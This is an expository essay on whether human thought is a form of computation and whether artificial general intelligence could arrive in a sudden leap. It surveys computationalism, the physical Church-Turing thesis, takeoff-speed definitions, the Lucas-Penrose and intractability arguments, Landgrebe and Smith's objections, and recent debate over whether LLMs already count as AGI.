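# Is human thought continuous with machine computation, and could general intelligence arrive in a sudden leap?

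## What the two questions ask

Whether human thought is continuous with machine computation is a question in the philosophy of mind. It has two parts, which are whether thinking is a kind of computation and, if so, whether people and present-day artificial intelligence (AI) systems differ only in how much of the same capacity they have. The second question is about how a technology develops. General intelligence would arrive in a sudden leap if AI went abruptly from limited ability to the all-round ability that people have, and the question is whether that could happen.

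Answering one of these questions does not settle the other, but people join them because it seems to. If the brain computes, the reasoning goes, then brains and AI systems lie on a single scale, and engineers who keep moving along it will gradually reach the human level. This does not follow, because two systems that only compute can still differ in kind. The same reasoning holds that if the brain does something no program can do, only a leap could bring AI to the human level. But if no program can do it, that is a reason to expect that AI will never reach that level.

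### Computation and the mind

An algorithm is an explicit, step-by-step procedure for answering a question or solving a problem, such as long division, that can be followed without ingenuity. In 1936 the mathematician Alan Turing made this informal notion exact by describing an imaginary device, the Turing machine. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Computational Theory of Mind* describes the device as having an endless tape of cells, which hold symbols from a finite alphabet, and a scanner that reads one cell at a time. The scanner is always in one of finitely many internal states. A fixed table specifies what the scanner does next (write, erase, or move one cell left or right) and which state it enters for each combination of state and symbol.

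Suppose three strokes on the tape stand for the number three. A machine that adds one needs a table of only two lines. On a stroke it moves right, and on a blank it writes a stroke and halts. Turing proved that there is also a universal machine, which can read a coded copy of any other machine's table and do whatever that machine would have done. Ordinary computers are universal in this sense until they run out of memory. The adding machine and the universal machine both only compute, but the adding machine could never multiply, however much time or tape it had.

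Computationalism is the view that thinking is computation, so that the right program could do what a mind does. Its supporters mean this literally. They hold that thinking depends on a pattern of steps, which silicon chips, neurons, or even pulleys and levers could carry out. They accept that the brain differs from a Turing machine in detail: it has finite memory, takes in sights and sounds, moves muscles, and may do many things at once or partly by chance. They also need not think that anyone could program a brain, since most Turing machines are not programmable either. Some philosophers object that a simulated mind would only mimic thought, just as a simulated storm produces no real rain. For forecasting, it matters more whether a program could do a mind's intellectual work, even if it lacked other things a mind has.

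### Language models, AGI and superintelligence

A large language model (LLM), the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, is a neural network. It turns an input into an output through layers of simple arithmetic, using a very large collection of adjustable numbers called weights. Developers train it first to predict text. Given a passage, the network assigns a probability to every possible next fragment of a word. The training program then computes a penalty, usually −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the network gave to the fragment that came next. The penalty is about 0.7 when *p* is one half and 4.6 when *p* is one in a hundred. The program adjusts the weights slightly to lower the penalty, and repeats this over an enormous amount of text. Developers then usually train the model further on examples of good answers, people's ratings of its replies, and problems whose solutions a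 computer can check.

Nobody writes an LLM's skills into the network by hand, but the finished model runs on ordinary general-purpose computers, one arithmetic step after another, so nobody disputes that it computes. People disagree about whether human thought is also computation and, if it is, whether it is the same kind of computation.

General intelligence is the ability to learn and solve problems across very many domains, including unfamiliar ones. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI that has this ability at about the human level, but authors differ widely on how capable an AI must be to qualify. The philosopher Eddy Keming Chen and three colleagues at the University of California San Diego use the individual person as their standard. According to Erika Johnson, who described their argument for the university, they require breadth across fields such as mathematics, language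 and practical reasoning, and strong performance within each, but not perfection or a humanlike design. They conclude that current LLMs already qualify.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, sets a much higher bar. His test case in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025) is an AI that writes a business plan, founds a company and grows it to a billion dollars in yearly revenue with no human intervention. The physicist David Deutsch, a founder of quantum computing, instead looks for a program that creates new explanations and chooses its own goals. The kind of AGI he describes in *Beyond Reward and Punishment* (2019) might abandon a winning line at chess for a more interesting one, or invent another game. In the TNO interview *David Deutsch on the development and application of AI* (2022), he called AI and AGI "almost the opposite of one another".

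The answer to the question about a leap depends on the standard for AGI. By Chen's standard AGI is already here, so whether it came suddenly is a question about the past, but by the standards of Byrnes and Deutsch it had not arrived when they wrote. Superintelligence is a further stage, in which AI far exceeds the best humans in nearly all intellectual work. Chen complains that people often confuse it with AGI. Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond.

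### Four meanings of "sudden"

Even with the bar fixed, "sudden" can mean at least four things, and a person may accept one of them while rejecting the others.

It can mean a difference in kind between minds. Two minds differ in degree when one has more of a capacity that both have, and in kind when one has a capacity that the other lacks. *Cognition spaces* (Solé, Seoane and colleagues, 2026) describes how biologists argue over the same distinction. Some think that a cell moving along a chemical trail, an animal perceiving and a person reasoning all rely on versions of the same processes, such as feedback and learning. Others reserve the word "cognition" for systems with particular equipment, such as a nervous system or the ability to manipulate symbols. The paper treats cognition as graded, but its map of known systems, based on features such as computational complexity, shows clusters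 with large empty regions between them. A graded capacity can therefore still have gaps among the systems that have it.

A difference in kind need not show up quickly. Deutsch believes that our ancestors were already thinking in a way no other ape does, and that little changed for hundreds of thousands of years afterward. Thane Ruthenis, who writes on AI alignment (the problem of getting AI to pursue the goals people intend), also allows for a delay. His *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment* (2023) separates the moment when the machinery of general intelligence forms inside an AI from the moment when its abilities visibly jump, although he thinks the gap could be very short.

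AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, defines the more exact idea of a discontinuity in *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*. A discontinuity occurs when one technological advance pushes some measure of progress substantially above what past progress would have led people to expect. Its size is the number of years of earlier progress that would have produced the same improvement. If a measure has been rising by *r* a year and one advance adds *d*, the size is *d*/*r* years. AI Impacts gives the example of a 2007 jump in the strength of chess programs on the SSDF list, a Swedish ranking, which equaled a bit over five years of earlier progress.

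How many years of progress a jump represents depends on how one extends the old trend, and AI Impacts leaves that to judgment. Suppose a measure rose from 50 to 100 last year and jumps to 800 this year. That is three years of progress if one expected the measure to double every year, but fourteen if one expected it to rise by 50 a year.

AI Impacts also excludes measures that start at zero. The number of Xootr scooters presumably went from zero to one on the first day of production, which counts as infinitely many years of progress in one step. The number of AGIs will also go from zero to one if anybody builds one, however gradual the progress leading up to it. The interesting measures are those on which people had already been making progress. AI Impacts suggests the ability to turn resources into profit as an example, since an economically revolutionary AGI should increase it.

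Progress can also be fast but smooth. Suppose a quantity doubles in eight years, then in four, then in two, then in one. The pattern never breaks, but anyone who had planned around the eight-year doubling would be unprepared. AI progress could follow this pattern through recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces better AI, which then does that research better. AI Impacts does not count such a loop as a discontinuity in the strict sense, because each step is only a little faster than the last. But it concedes that if growth sped up enough, "it would be much like a discontinuity from our perspective".

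Surprise depends on the onlookers as much as on the technology. OpenAI released the language model GPT-3 in 2020. ChatGPT, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes as an improved version of GPT-3, came out in 2022 and drew wide public attention. A person who first encountered the technology that year could easily have perceived a leap, while a specialist had seen two years of development. Conversely, a real discontinuity does not surprise people who correctly predicted it.

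### Christiano's test for a slow takeoff

"Fast" and "slow" also need definitions. The philosopher Nick Bostrom sorted takeoffs by duration. A fast one takes minutes to days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, proposed a test based on the order of events instead. In the version given in AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling*, takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a four-year interval that ends before the first one-year doubling begins. Similarly, an eight-year doubling has to come before a two-year one.

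An economy growing at 3 percent a year takes about 23 years to double. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19 percent a year, and doubling in one year requires 100 percent. The test is therefore whether the world would go through a period of extraordinary but intermediate growth before even faster growth. Successive doublings that take eight, four, two and one years would pass the test but take only fifteen years in total, so "slow" is a misleading word for it. When AI Impacts looked for past failures of the test, it found only two apparent cases, both before 3000 BC, the earlier one around the beginning of agriculture.

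World output is an imperfect stand-in for AI ability, however. *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* shows this by splitting the economy into a part that AI drives and a part that it does not. In an invented example, the AI part starts at 0.1 out of a total of 100 and grows tenfold every year, while the rest stands still. Total output at yearly intervals is then roughly 100, 101, 110, 200 and 1,100. The first one-year doubling begins shortly after the second year, when output has risen by only about 12 percent, so no four-year doubling has come before it. By Christiano's test this takeoff is fast, even though the AI part stayed on its trend throughout. The test can also miss a jump in the laboratory if firms are slow to use the new system. It measures how much warning the economy would give, which is useful, but it cannot by itself show whether the underlying technology advanced smoothly.

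### Where six positions fall

The table sets the two questions side by side. Its last row covers the AI entrepreneur Jobst Landgrebe and the philosopher Barry Smith, who co-wrote *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022).

| Author | Is the mind computation? | Is a leap expected? |
|---|---|---|
| Deutsch | Yes: all thinking is a form of computation | Yes, in kind: adding functions to today's AI will not add up to generality |
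| Ruthenis | Yes: general intelligence is an algorithm that humans have | Yes: a system either has it or does not |
| Byrnes | Yes: the brain runs a learning algorithm that nobody has yet worked out | Yes: takeoff will be sharp once somebody does |
| Christiano | Takes no stand: the output test needs no theory of mind | No, on balance: the economy will speed up in stages |
| Chen and co-authors | In effect, yes: programs already have general intelligence | Takes no stand |
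| Landgrebe and Smith | No: no computer can emulate the system that produces human thought | No: machines will never reach general intelligence |

Some of these entries are less firm than they look in a table. Christiano is a gradualist, so he expects AI ability to rise without a discontinuity, whether slowly or fast. But *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, reports that he gave a fast takeoff about one chance in three. Chen and his co-authors argue from what LLMs can do and don't explain how brains work, so they accept the practical consequence of computationalism more than the theory.

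Deutsch's "yes" is the hardest to compare with the others. In his essay "Creative blocks", on the website of the Oxford Martin School, he wrote that AGI must be possible but that the field had made "no progress whatever" in six decades. If so, the trend is flat at zero, and the arrival of AGI would be a jump of the scooter kind, which AI Impacts does not count. He is committed to a difference in kind. How quickly the rest of the world would then change, whether within days or within generations, is a separate question.

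Three of the six combine computationalism with the expectation of a leap, so accepting that the mind is computational leaves open whether progress will be gradual. None of the six rejects computationalism and still expects a leap. Rejecting it comes close to ruling out a leap to general intelligence, because someone who thinks that no program could do what a mind does has little reason to expect a program to start doing it suddenly. They could still expect machines to make abrupt gains in narrower abilities, such as breaking codes or designing drugs, without thinking.

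## The argument that human thought is computation

The usual case for computationalism starts from physics, not from anything computers have achieved so far. It has three premises and a conclusion.

1. The brain is a physical system.
2. A computer can simulate any finite physical system as accurately as one likes.
3. Thinking depends on what the brain does, not on its material.
4. So a computer with the right program could think.

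The first premise is the least disputed, though someone who believes in an immaterial soul would reject it. Even Landgrebe and Smith (2026), who deny that any machine will reach general intelligence, describe their position in *Why machines will still not rule the world* as a version of strict materialism. The second premise is a conjecture about physics and the third is a philosophical thesis, and nobody has proved either.

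### The physical Church-Turing thesis

People often support the second premise by appealing to a different claim, the Church-Turing thesis. In 1936 Turing and the logician Alonzo Church each proposed, in different terms, that a Turing machine can compute anything that a person can compute by following a mechanical procedure. Almost everybody accepts this. But the philosophers Copeland and Shagrir point out in *Physical Computability Theses* that the thesis concerns a human activity. In the 1930s a "computer" was a clerk who did calculations by rote. The thesis covers what such clerks can do by following rules, so it does not settle what their brains do the rest of the time, or what storms and stars do.

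The physical Church-Turing thesis is a claim about nature, and Copeland and Shagrir distinguish three versions of increasing strength. On the modest version, a Turing machine can compute every function that any physical computing system computes. On the bold version, a universal Turing machine can simulate every finite physical system to any specified accuracy. The super-bold version adds that a Turing machine can answer every question about how a physical system behaves. For example, a program may be able to give the planets' positions on any chosen date, yet there may be no program that can settle whether their orbits stay stable forever, because that question covers infinitely many dates. The argument about minds needs only the bold version, because a simulated brain has to do what a brain would do next, which doesn't require predicting the brain's whole future.

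Deutsch (1985), in *Quantum theory, the Church-Turing principle and the universal quantum computer*, proposed that a universal computer, working by finite means, can simulate every finite physical system perfectly rather than approximately. "Finite means" requires that each step change only a finite part of the machine, depend only on a finite part, and follow a rule that can be written down in full. A Turing machine cannot perfectly simulate every finite system in classical physics, because quantities such as position vary continuously and there are more possible states than finite strings of symbols to describe them. Deutsch therefore designed a universal quantum computer, whose memory obeys quantum theory, and argued that known physics allows it to simulate every real finite system perfectly.

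His machine does some tasks faster than a Turing machine, but it computes exactly the same functions of whole numbers. If brains used quantum effects, an ordinary computer might simulate them far too slowly to be useful, but that alone would not put thinking beyond computation.

Deutsch gives the principle the same standing as the conservation of energy. No single experiment could refute it, because nobody could check that every one of infinitely many programs fails to simulate some object. A well-tested physical theory that contradicted it would refute it. Copeland and Shagrir describe an imagined case that uses the warped spacetime around a huge rotating black hole. A computer runs a program forever, while an observer on a different path experiences that time as a single hour. The computer sends a signal if the program stops. If no signal arrives within the hour, the observer knows that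 the program never stops. No Turing machine can work out, for every program, whether it stops. Critics reply that the signal might destroy its receiver and that an endless calculation may need endless memory. Copeland and Shagrir conclude that all three versions are open empirical hypotheses.

This matters less for minds than for physics. A computer near a black hole could refute the bold thesis without affecting the argument about brains, unless brains worked the same way. That argument needs only the narrower conjecture that neurons obey laws a computer can follow, and computers routinely solve the equations that neuroscientists use for nerve signals. The simulation also seems not to need perfect accuracy. People keep thinking while the temperature and chemistry of their brains fluctuate, so thought should survive smaller errors in a simulation.

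### Why the material might not matter

The third premise comes from functionalism, the view that a mental state is defined by how it interacts with the senses, behavior and other mental states. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits Hilary Putnam with bringing the computational version into philosophy in 1967. Putnam argued that very different bodies, including that of an imaginary Martian made of silicon, could have the same mental state. If functionalism is right, a program that reproduced all of a mental state's interactions would have that state too.

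Some people object to this premise because a simulated storm gets no one wet. Rapaport (2022), in *Will AI Succeed?*, answers that not everything a computer does is mere simulation. A program that composes in the style of Bach really writes music, good or bad. The same holds for proofs, translations and chess moves, where the product is information. Much of thinking seems to be like this too. Consciousness is a harder case, but forecasts of AI's abilities need the premise to hold only for intellectual work.

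### Determinism and chance

Some people resist the argument because computers seem rigid and brains do not. A system is deterministic if its complete state at one moment allows only one next state. Turing's machines are deterministic because their tables specify exactly one step for each situation. Brains may not be, since the tiny gates in a neuron's membrane open and close partly at random as heat jostles them, and a signal that reaches the junction between two neurons often fails to cross. This noise could still be deterministic if it could be predicted from the position and speed of every molecule. On the usual reading of quantum theory, though, some events are not deterministic. Nothing about a radioactive atom, for example, determines in advance when it will decay. It is unclear whether quantum chance ever affects what a person thinks.

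The argument works either way, because programs can use chance too. An engineer can connect a computer to a device that measures electrical or quantum noise. More often, a program uses pseudo-random numbers, which come from a fixed formula but look patternless. For example, a program can start with 7, multiply by 5, add 3 and keep the remainder after dividing by 16, then repeat these steps on each result. The sequence begins 7, 6, 1, 8, 11, 10, 5, 12, and it reaches every number from 0 to 15 before it repeats. Practical generators use much larger numbers and take far longer to repeat. In a chatbot, the software around the LLM usually uses pseudo-random numbers to pick the next fragment of text according to the network's probabilities, which is one reason the same question can get different answers.

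Deutsch defines two systems as equivalent if no experiment could tell their results apart statistically. A simulation of a person who wavers between tea and coffee therefore has to choose each drink with the same probability as the person, but it doesn't have to make the same choice on a given morning, just as a simulated coin doesn't have to match a particular real coin on every toss.

The one real complication is randomness. Church showed in 1940 that no program can generate an infinite, genuinely random sequence. According to Copeland and Shagrir, some philosophers conclude that the bold thesis is false if nature contains a source of endless random digits, which is an open question. But a human life contains only finitely many chance events, and a program can reproduce any finite sequence, if only by storing it. To escape simulation, a mind would have to depend on a difference between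 true and pseudo-random digits that never shows up in finite behavior, and it is hard to see what that difference could be.

The argument requires the brain to be computable, which is different from being deterministic. A fair coin is not deterministic, but a program can match its odds, so a brain full of coin tosses would not defeat the argument. Suppose instead that a box takes the text of any program and lights up if and only if that program would eventually stop. The box is deterministic, since the same text always gets the same response, but Turing proved that no program could do its job. A brain that relied on such a box would defeat the argument.

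### Gödel's theorem and the Lucas-Penrose argument

Rapaport holds that only a logical or mathematical argument could prove that some part of thinking is not computable, because computability is a mathematical notion. The philosopher John Lucas made such an argument in 1961, and the physicist Roger Penrose developed it in books from 1989 and 1994.

Lucas and Penrose start from a theorem that Kurt Gödel published in 1931. A formal system is a set of axioms with mechanical rules for deriving theorems, so a program can list everything the system proves. Gödel's theorem applies to any such system *F* that can express ordinary arithmetic and is consistent, meaning that it never proves both a statement and its denial. Gödel showed how to construct a sentence *G*, about whole numbers, that is true exactly when *F* cannot prove it. He then showed that a consistent *F* cannot prove *G*, so *G* is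 true. Lucas and Penrose observe that a person can follow this reasoning and see that *G* is true, while *F* can never prove it. Because this holds for every such *F*, they conclude that no program can equal human mathematical insight.

Gödel's reasoning shows that *if* *F* is consistent, then *G* is true, and for the standard systems *F* can prove that conditional statement too. To assert *G* itself, a person also has to know that *F* is consistent, and this is the argument's weak point. Mathematicians have good grounds for believing that the systems in textbooks are consistent. But the argument needs a system that captures everything a person's own mathematical reasoning could produce. That system would be enormous, nobody has written it down, and it might not be consistent. The logician Gottlob Frege spent years building a foundation for arithmetic before Bertrand Russell found a contradiction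 in it in 1902. So a person could be equivalent to a program and still be unable to recognize that the program's Gödel sentence is true.

In *Is Intelligence Non-Computational Dynamical Coupling?*, the philosopher Simon (2024) also doubts that people can always recognize the truth of such sentences. He adds that even if they could, the ability to get by in a complicated world might still be wholly computational. If Penrose were right, the second premise would be false, because some physical process in the brain would do something that no Turing machine can do. Penrose accepts this and looks for that process in physics that nobody has yet worked out.

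### Continuous quantities and dynamical systems

Another objection is that brains are not digital, but analog computation is also computation, and Simon explicitly counts it when he defends the view that the brain is a computer. A digital computer handles separate symbols, while an analog computer represents information by continuous quantities such as voltages or the angles of shafts. Vannevar Bush's Differential Analyser of 1931 solved equations in this way. The physiologist Ralph Gerard argued in 1951 that neurons also compute this way, and he may have been at least partly right.

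A digital machine can also approximate an analog one. The philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini argued that the bold thesis must fail in a continuous world, because most continuous quantities have infinitely many digits, which nobody can write on a tape. Copeland and Shagrir reply that this objection applies only if the accuracy must be perfect. Their version of the thesis requires accuracy up to a chosen limit, and a program can use as many digits as that limit needs.

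Simulating a system takes more computation when small errors grow quickly. Suppose an error in a brain simulation doubled every hundredth of a second. After one second it would have grown by a factor of 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, so the program would need roughly thirty extra decimal digits at the start. A computer can easily store those digits, but no instrument could measure a living brain so finely. The simulation could still follow one course that such a brain might take, but it couldn't predict which course a particular brain will take. Some differential equations also have solutions that are not computable, but nobody has shown that the brain depends on one of these equations.

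In the 1990s the philosopher Tim van Gelder and others argued that cognition is better understood as a dynamical system, in which several quantities change continuously and affect one another. Van Gelder's favorite example was the Watt governor, which kept steam engines at a steady speed. When the engine speeds up, two spinning weights swing outward and close the steam valve, and when the engine slows, the weights drop and reopen it. No part of the device reads a number or follows a list of instructions. Simon answers that engineers can predict a governor's behavior very well with equations, and that artificial neural networks can run many dynamical models of the mind.

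Van Gelder's point exposes a gap in the argument from physics. A planet moves without computing its orbit, even though a program can predict its motion. Likewise, showing that a computer can simulate the brain does not show that the brain itself computes. Computationalism claims both that the right program could do what a mind does and that thinking is literally computation. The argument from physics supports the first claim better, and that is the claim that matters for AI.

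### Is human-like behavior too hard to learn?

A program with human-like cognition could exist and still be impossible to find. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), the cognitive scientists van Rooij, Guest and colleagues claimed to prove that creating such a system is intractable. They conclude that any AI that companies build soon can be no more than a decoy. They still regard computationalism, the idea that cognition is computation, as a useful tool for science, but they dispute the step from explaining the mind as a computation to building one.

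A problem is intractable if the number of steps needed to solve it grows faster than any fixed power of the problem's size. For example, if a problem of size *n* takes 2ⁿ steps, then one of size 100 takes about 10³⁰, and a machine doing a billion steps a second would need about 40 trillion years.

*Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (Guerzhoy, 2024) describes the formal problem, which its inventors call AI-by-Learning. A learner receives examples of situations paired with human behavior. It must find a program, no longer than a set limit, that picks suitable behavior at least slightly more often than chance. If 50 of 1,000 possible responses suit a situation, blind guessing succeeds 5 percent of the time, so the program must do slightly better than that. The claim is that nobody can efficiently meet even this low standard.

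The proof works by reduction. It shows that a method for solving this problem quickly could also solve Perfect-vs-Chance, a problem that computer scientists regard as intractable. Each example in Perfect-vs-Chance pairs a string of bits with one further bit. Either some short program predicts the further bit every time, or no short program does noticeably better than a coin toss, and the task is to determine which is true. An efficient learner could be used to do this by giving it the examples and checking whether the program it returned beat chance.

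Guerzhoy, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, traces the flaw to the examples. In the informal account they are records of how people behave, but in the formal proof they can come from any source that a computer can efficiently sample, including codes designed to be unpredictable. The proof shows that no method can efficiently learn every such source, which computer scientists have known since the 1980s. It does not show that human behavior is hard to learn. Human behavior has a great deal of structure; a record of people's chess moves, for instance, reflects the rules of chess.

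The mathematics of the proof stays the same if "human-like behavior" is replaced with "the correct labels for the photographs in the ImageNet collection". The proof would then imply that learning to label those photographs is intractable, but a neural network learned to do so in 2012. It would also rule out learning to tell bright images from dark ones.

A defender could look for human behavior that really is unlearnable. Guerzhoy considers people who encrypt messages with a secret key. No learner could predict their output without the key, but we can infer little about ordinary thinking from this case. He also notes that real learning systems have built-in biases that a worst-case analysis does not account for. For example, the design of an image network suits natural images. He does not claim to have shown that human-like AI is learnable, which remains an open question. Even a sound proof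 would have limited only what people can build by learning from examples. It would not have refuted the four-step argument, which is about what could exist.

### Landgrebe and Smith on systems nobody can model

Landgrebe and Smith's argument is also about what people can build. Computers run algorithms, which implement mathematical models, and Landgrebe and Smith say people cannot make an adequate model of a complex system. They define a complex system as one that keeps evolving, takes in energy, depends on its context and has no stable set of possible states, and they count every organism as one.

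The formal part of their case uses ergodicity. A process is ergodic if the average over one long history equals the average over all possible histories. To show how the two can differ, they borrow a gamble from the physicist Ole Peters. In each round, a fair coin flip multiplies a player's wealth by either 1.5 or 0.6. The mean of the two factors is 1.05, so average wealth across a large crowd of players grows by 5 percent a round. But a player who wins once and loses once ends up with 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9 times their starting wealth. This is a factor of √0.9, or about 0.949, per round, a loss of roughly 5 percent.

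After 100 rounds, the mean has grown by a factor of 1.05¹⁰⁰, or about 130. The typical player, with 50 wins and 50 losses, has 0.9⁵⁰ of the stake left, or about 0.5 percent. On a stake of $100, the mean is around $13,000 and the typical result is 52 cents. Only about 14 percent of players finish ahead. More than half of the mean comes from the roughly one in 60,000 players who win at least 71 rounds.

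This process is non-ergodic, but a few lines of code can simulate it exactly. The program starts with the stake and repeatedly multiplies it by 1.5 or 0.6, chosen at random. One can also list every outcome and its probability in advance. A player who wins *k* of 100 rounds ends with 1.5ᵏ × 0.6¹⁰⁰⁻ᵏ times the stake, and the probability of winning exactly *k* rounds is the number of ways to choose *k* rounds out of 100, divided by 2¹⁰⁰. So non-ergodicity does not make a process impossible to model or compute.

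Non-ergodicity does make averages misleading. Someone who looked only at the crowd's total wealth would advise everybody to play, while someone who watched single rounds would notice that the two factors never change and that each comes up half the time, and would give better advice. A learner can therefore cope with a non-ergodic process if something in it stays stable enough to learn. Landgrebe and Smith warn that the gamble is a simple case and does not generalize to real complex systems, which they say lack recurring patterns. Their conclusion then depends on that further claim, which the mathematics of ergodicity does not establish.

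Landgrebe and Smith connect the claim to machine learning through the assumption that training data and later use come from the same fixed distribution. If the world shifts, good results in training don't guarantee good results afterward. This is true, and engineers worry about it constantly, but a system can still work without a guarantee. They also hold that human brains respond adequately to non-ergodic processes without any preparation, so as materialists they must allow that some arrangement of matter can do this.

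Their direct answer to the argument from physics is more careful than their paper's title suggests. They "do not claim that a complex system's dynamics are uncomputable once known". Their objection is that we cannot obtain the model. Simulating a brain from the laws of physics would require its Hamiltonian, the expression for its energy that determines how it changes, and the starting state of roughly 10²⁶ interacting particles and of the surroundings, which nobody can measure. They add that an exact copy of one brain would follow only one possible history and would not predict an open world.

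Even if all of this is true, it does not undermine the conclusion that a computer could think. People do not predict an open world either. Simon notes that someone who cannot know next month's weather packs both suntan lotion and an umbrella. He argues that if "coping" with complex systems means mastering them, humans do not cope, and if it means getting by, nobody has shown that it requires an adequate model. He also distinguishes copying a particular brain from making another of the same general type. Meteorologists cannot say which houses a given hurricane will hit, but they can simulate a storm that behaves as hurricanes do. Likewise, an artificial mind could be intelligent without replicating any particular person's mind.

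Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, a response to the first version of Landgrebe and Smith's book, similarly argues that they claim a mathematical impossibility but support only the claim that current mathematics has no method for modeling complex systems. To show that no method could exist, they would need a proof comparable to Turing's proof about whether programs halt, and they offer none. Rapaport adds that every model leaves things out, and that thinking may depend on leaving things out, because a creature that attended to everything could not act.

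The central dispute is whether a system that learns needs such a model at all. The developers of an LLM do not write down equations for conversation, and the brain evolved without any. Landgrebe and Smith reply that a trained network is itself an implicit model. They accept a theorem that a large enough network can approximate any continuous function over a bounded range. But as they rightly say, the theorem does not show that training on limited data will find the right weights, or that there is a fixed function to find in a changing world.

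That moves the disagreement from mathematics to evidence. Landgrebe and Smith say they are confident that learning systems cannot acquire models that stay reliable as conditions keep changing. They may be right about some kinds of system. But this is a prediction, so tests on unfamiliar problems can provide evidence for or against it, which they could not do for a theorem. The second half of their paper accordingly disputes the value of existing benchmarks.

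### What follows for machines

None of these objections shows that a computer could not think. The Lucas-Penrose argument would show this if it worked, but it assumes that people can recognize the consistency of a system that may describe their own minds. The intractability proof and the argument from complex systems are about how hard it would be to build a thinking machine. The positive case is still conditional. If brains obey computable laws and thinking depends on what a brain does, then machine thought is possible in principle.

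That conclusion covers a very large range of machines, but it does not identify the right program, and it sets no limit on how long people might take to find it or how much hardware it would need. Deutsch, for one, combines it with the view that generality comes in a single jump, but that view needs a separate argument.

The conclusion also does not show that present AI works as people do. If the physical thesis is right, a computer can simulate a hurricane or a stomach, not only a brain, so an LLM and a brain could both be computable and have almost nothing else in common. To learn how alike they are, one has to compare what each can do and how it does it.

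## Whether today's AI differs from human thought only in degree

The best-known recent case for continuity is based on what people and AI systems can do. Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) argued in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a comment in *Nature*, that current LLMs have general intelligence in the same sense as individual people. They reasoned by inference to the best explanation. We can't look inside another person's head to check for understanding. We credit people with intelligence because it best explains how they talk, act and solve problems, so they argued that we should credit LLMs with intelligence for the same behavior.

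The comment sorts the evidence into three tiers. As Johnson describes them, the Turing-test tier requires basic literacy and adequate conversation. The expert tier requires gold-medal results at olympiads, PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The superhuman tier requires revolutionary scientific discoveries. Chen and his co-authors judged that the best LLMs had reached the first two tiers and that this is enough, since hardly any person reaches the third. In a Turing test at their university in March 2025, judges took the LLM GPT-4.5 for a human 73 percent of the time, more often than they took the real humans for human.

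They answer many objections by asking whether critics would hold a person to the same standard. For example, LLMs sometimes state falsehoods confidently, but people also have false memories and insist on them. They also answer the objection that LLMs lack a model of the world. In a passage quoted in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a post on the philosophy blog Daily Nous, they say that a world model requires only the ability to predict what would happen if circumstances were different.

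A success is stronger evidence of intelligence when a system would be less likely to succeed without it. The success multiplies the odds that the system is intelligent by the chance that an intelligent system would succeed, divided by the chance that an unintelligent one would. Suppose an intelligent system solves a certain problem nine times out of ten. If an unintelligent system would solve it one time in ten, a success multiplies the odds by nine. But if an unintelligent system could have copied the answer, and would succeed eight times in ten, a success multiplies the odds by only about 1.1. It can therefore be fair to ask for more evidence from a machine than from a person if the machine could plausibly have succeeded without intelligence.

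### Known mechanisms and look-up tables

Two letters in *Nature* disputed the inference. Vannacci (2026), in *AI and the human mind*, objected that the human mind is a black box in a way that LLMs are not. Nobody fully understands how human minds work, so intelligence is the best explanation available for what people do. Engineers built LLMs, however, and know that they work by predicting the next fragment of text. Vannacci considers this enough to explain their behavior, and argues that to establish that an AI is intelligent, one would have to show that its known mechanism cannot fully account for what it does.

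But next-word prediction describes what the training rewarded, not what the network learned to do to predict well. For example, being able to work out a proof helps in predicting the last line of a correct one. Leon Bergen, who co-wrote the comment, told Johnson that "we do not understand why we were successful" in building these systems. Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2025), in *A rebuttal of two common deflationary stances against LLM cognition*, likewise argue that people who call LLMs "just next-token predictors" need to justify that claim further.

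Vannacci's standard would also rule out human intelligence if neuroscientists one day explained all human behavior in terms of cells and signals. A known mechanism would then fully account for that behavior, yet nobody would conclude that people had never been intelligent.

The other letter came from Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, who set out their case at greater length online. *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* argues that different processes can produce the same outputs. In a 1964 experiment, pigeons learned to tell photographs with people in them from photographs without, even when the pictures were new, but this did not show that they could reason flexibly about anything else. The three also cite a comparison in which people and LLMs rated the reliability of news sources. Their final ratings often agreed, but when the evidence was thin or conflicting, people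 tended to withhold judgment and the LLMs tended to answer confidently. This is good evidence that the processes differ, but people can be overconfident too, to varying degrees, so overconfidence alone does not make the difference one of kind.

In the Daily Nous discussion, the philosopher Tim Maudlin imagined a table that lists a suitable reply to every possible typed input. A computer that only looked up entries in the table could pass any test given by keyboard, yet nobody would call the computer intelligent, only the people who programmed it. Such a table could not exist in practice, because a vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10⁴⁰⁰ strings of 100 words, while the visible universe contains about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Maudlin says the size doesn't matter, because the example shows that good outputs don't guarantee intelligence.

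He is right about that, but an inference to the best explanation does not need a guarantee. An LLM is much too small to be such a table, so it must have picked up regularities that let it give replies nobody stored. Also, somebody would have to know an answer before putting it in the table, so a table could not explain how a machine solves problems that no person has solved.

### Contaminated tests and new proofs

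Most of the evidence for the expert tier comes from benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems. A benchmark is contaminated if its questions or answers were in a model's training data. A high score may then reflect stored skill or memory more than fresh reasoning. This is Landgrebe and Smith's main reply to the evidence from test scores.

One of their examples is SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems from real projects on which the best systems scored nearly 80 percent. OpenAI stopped reporting results on it in February 2026. Its staff had audited 138 problems that a strong model did not solve consistently and found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4 percent). Some tests rejected correct solutions, which lowers scores. The staff also found that models from several developers could reproduce some of the official solutions from memory, which raises scores.

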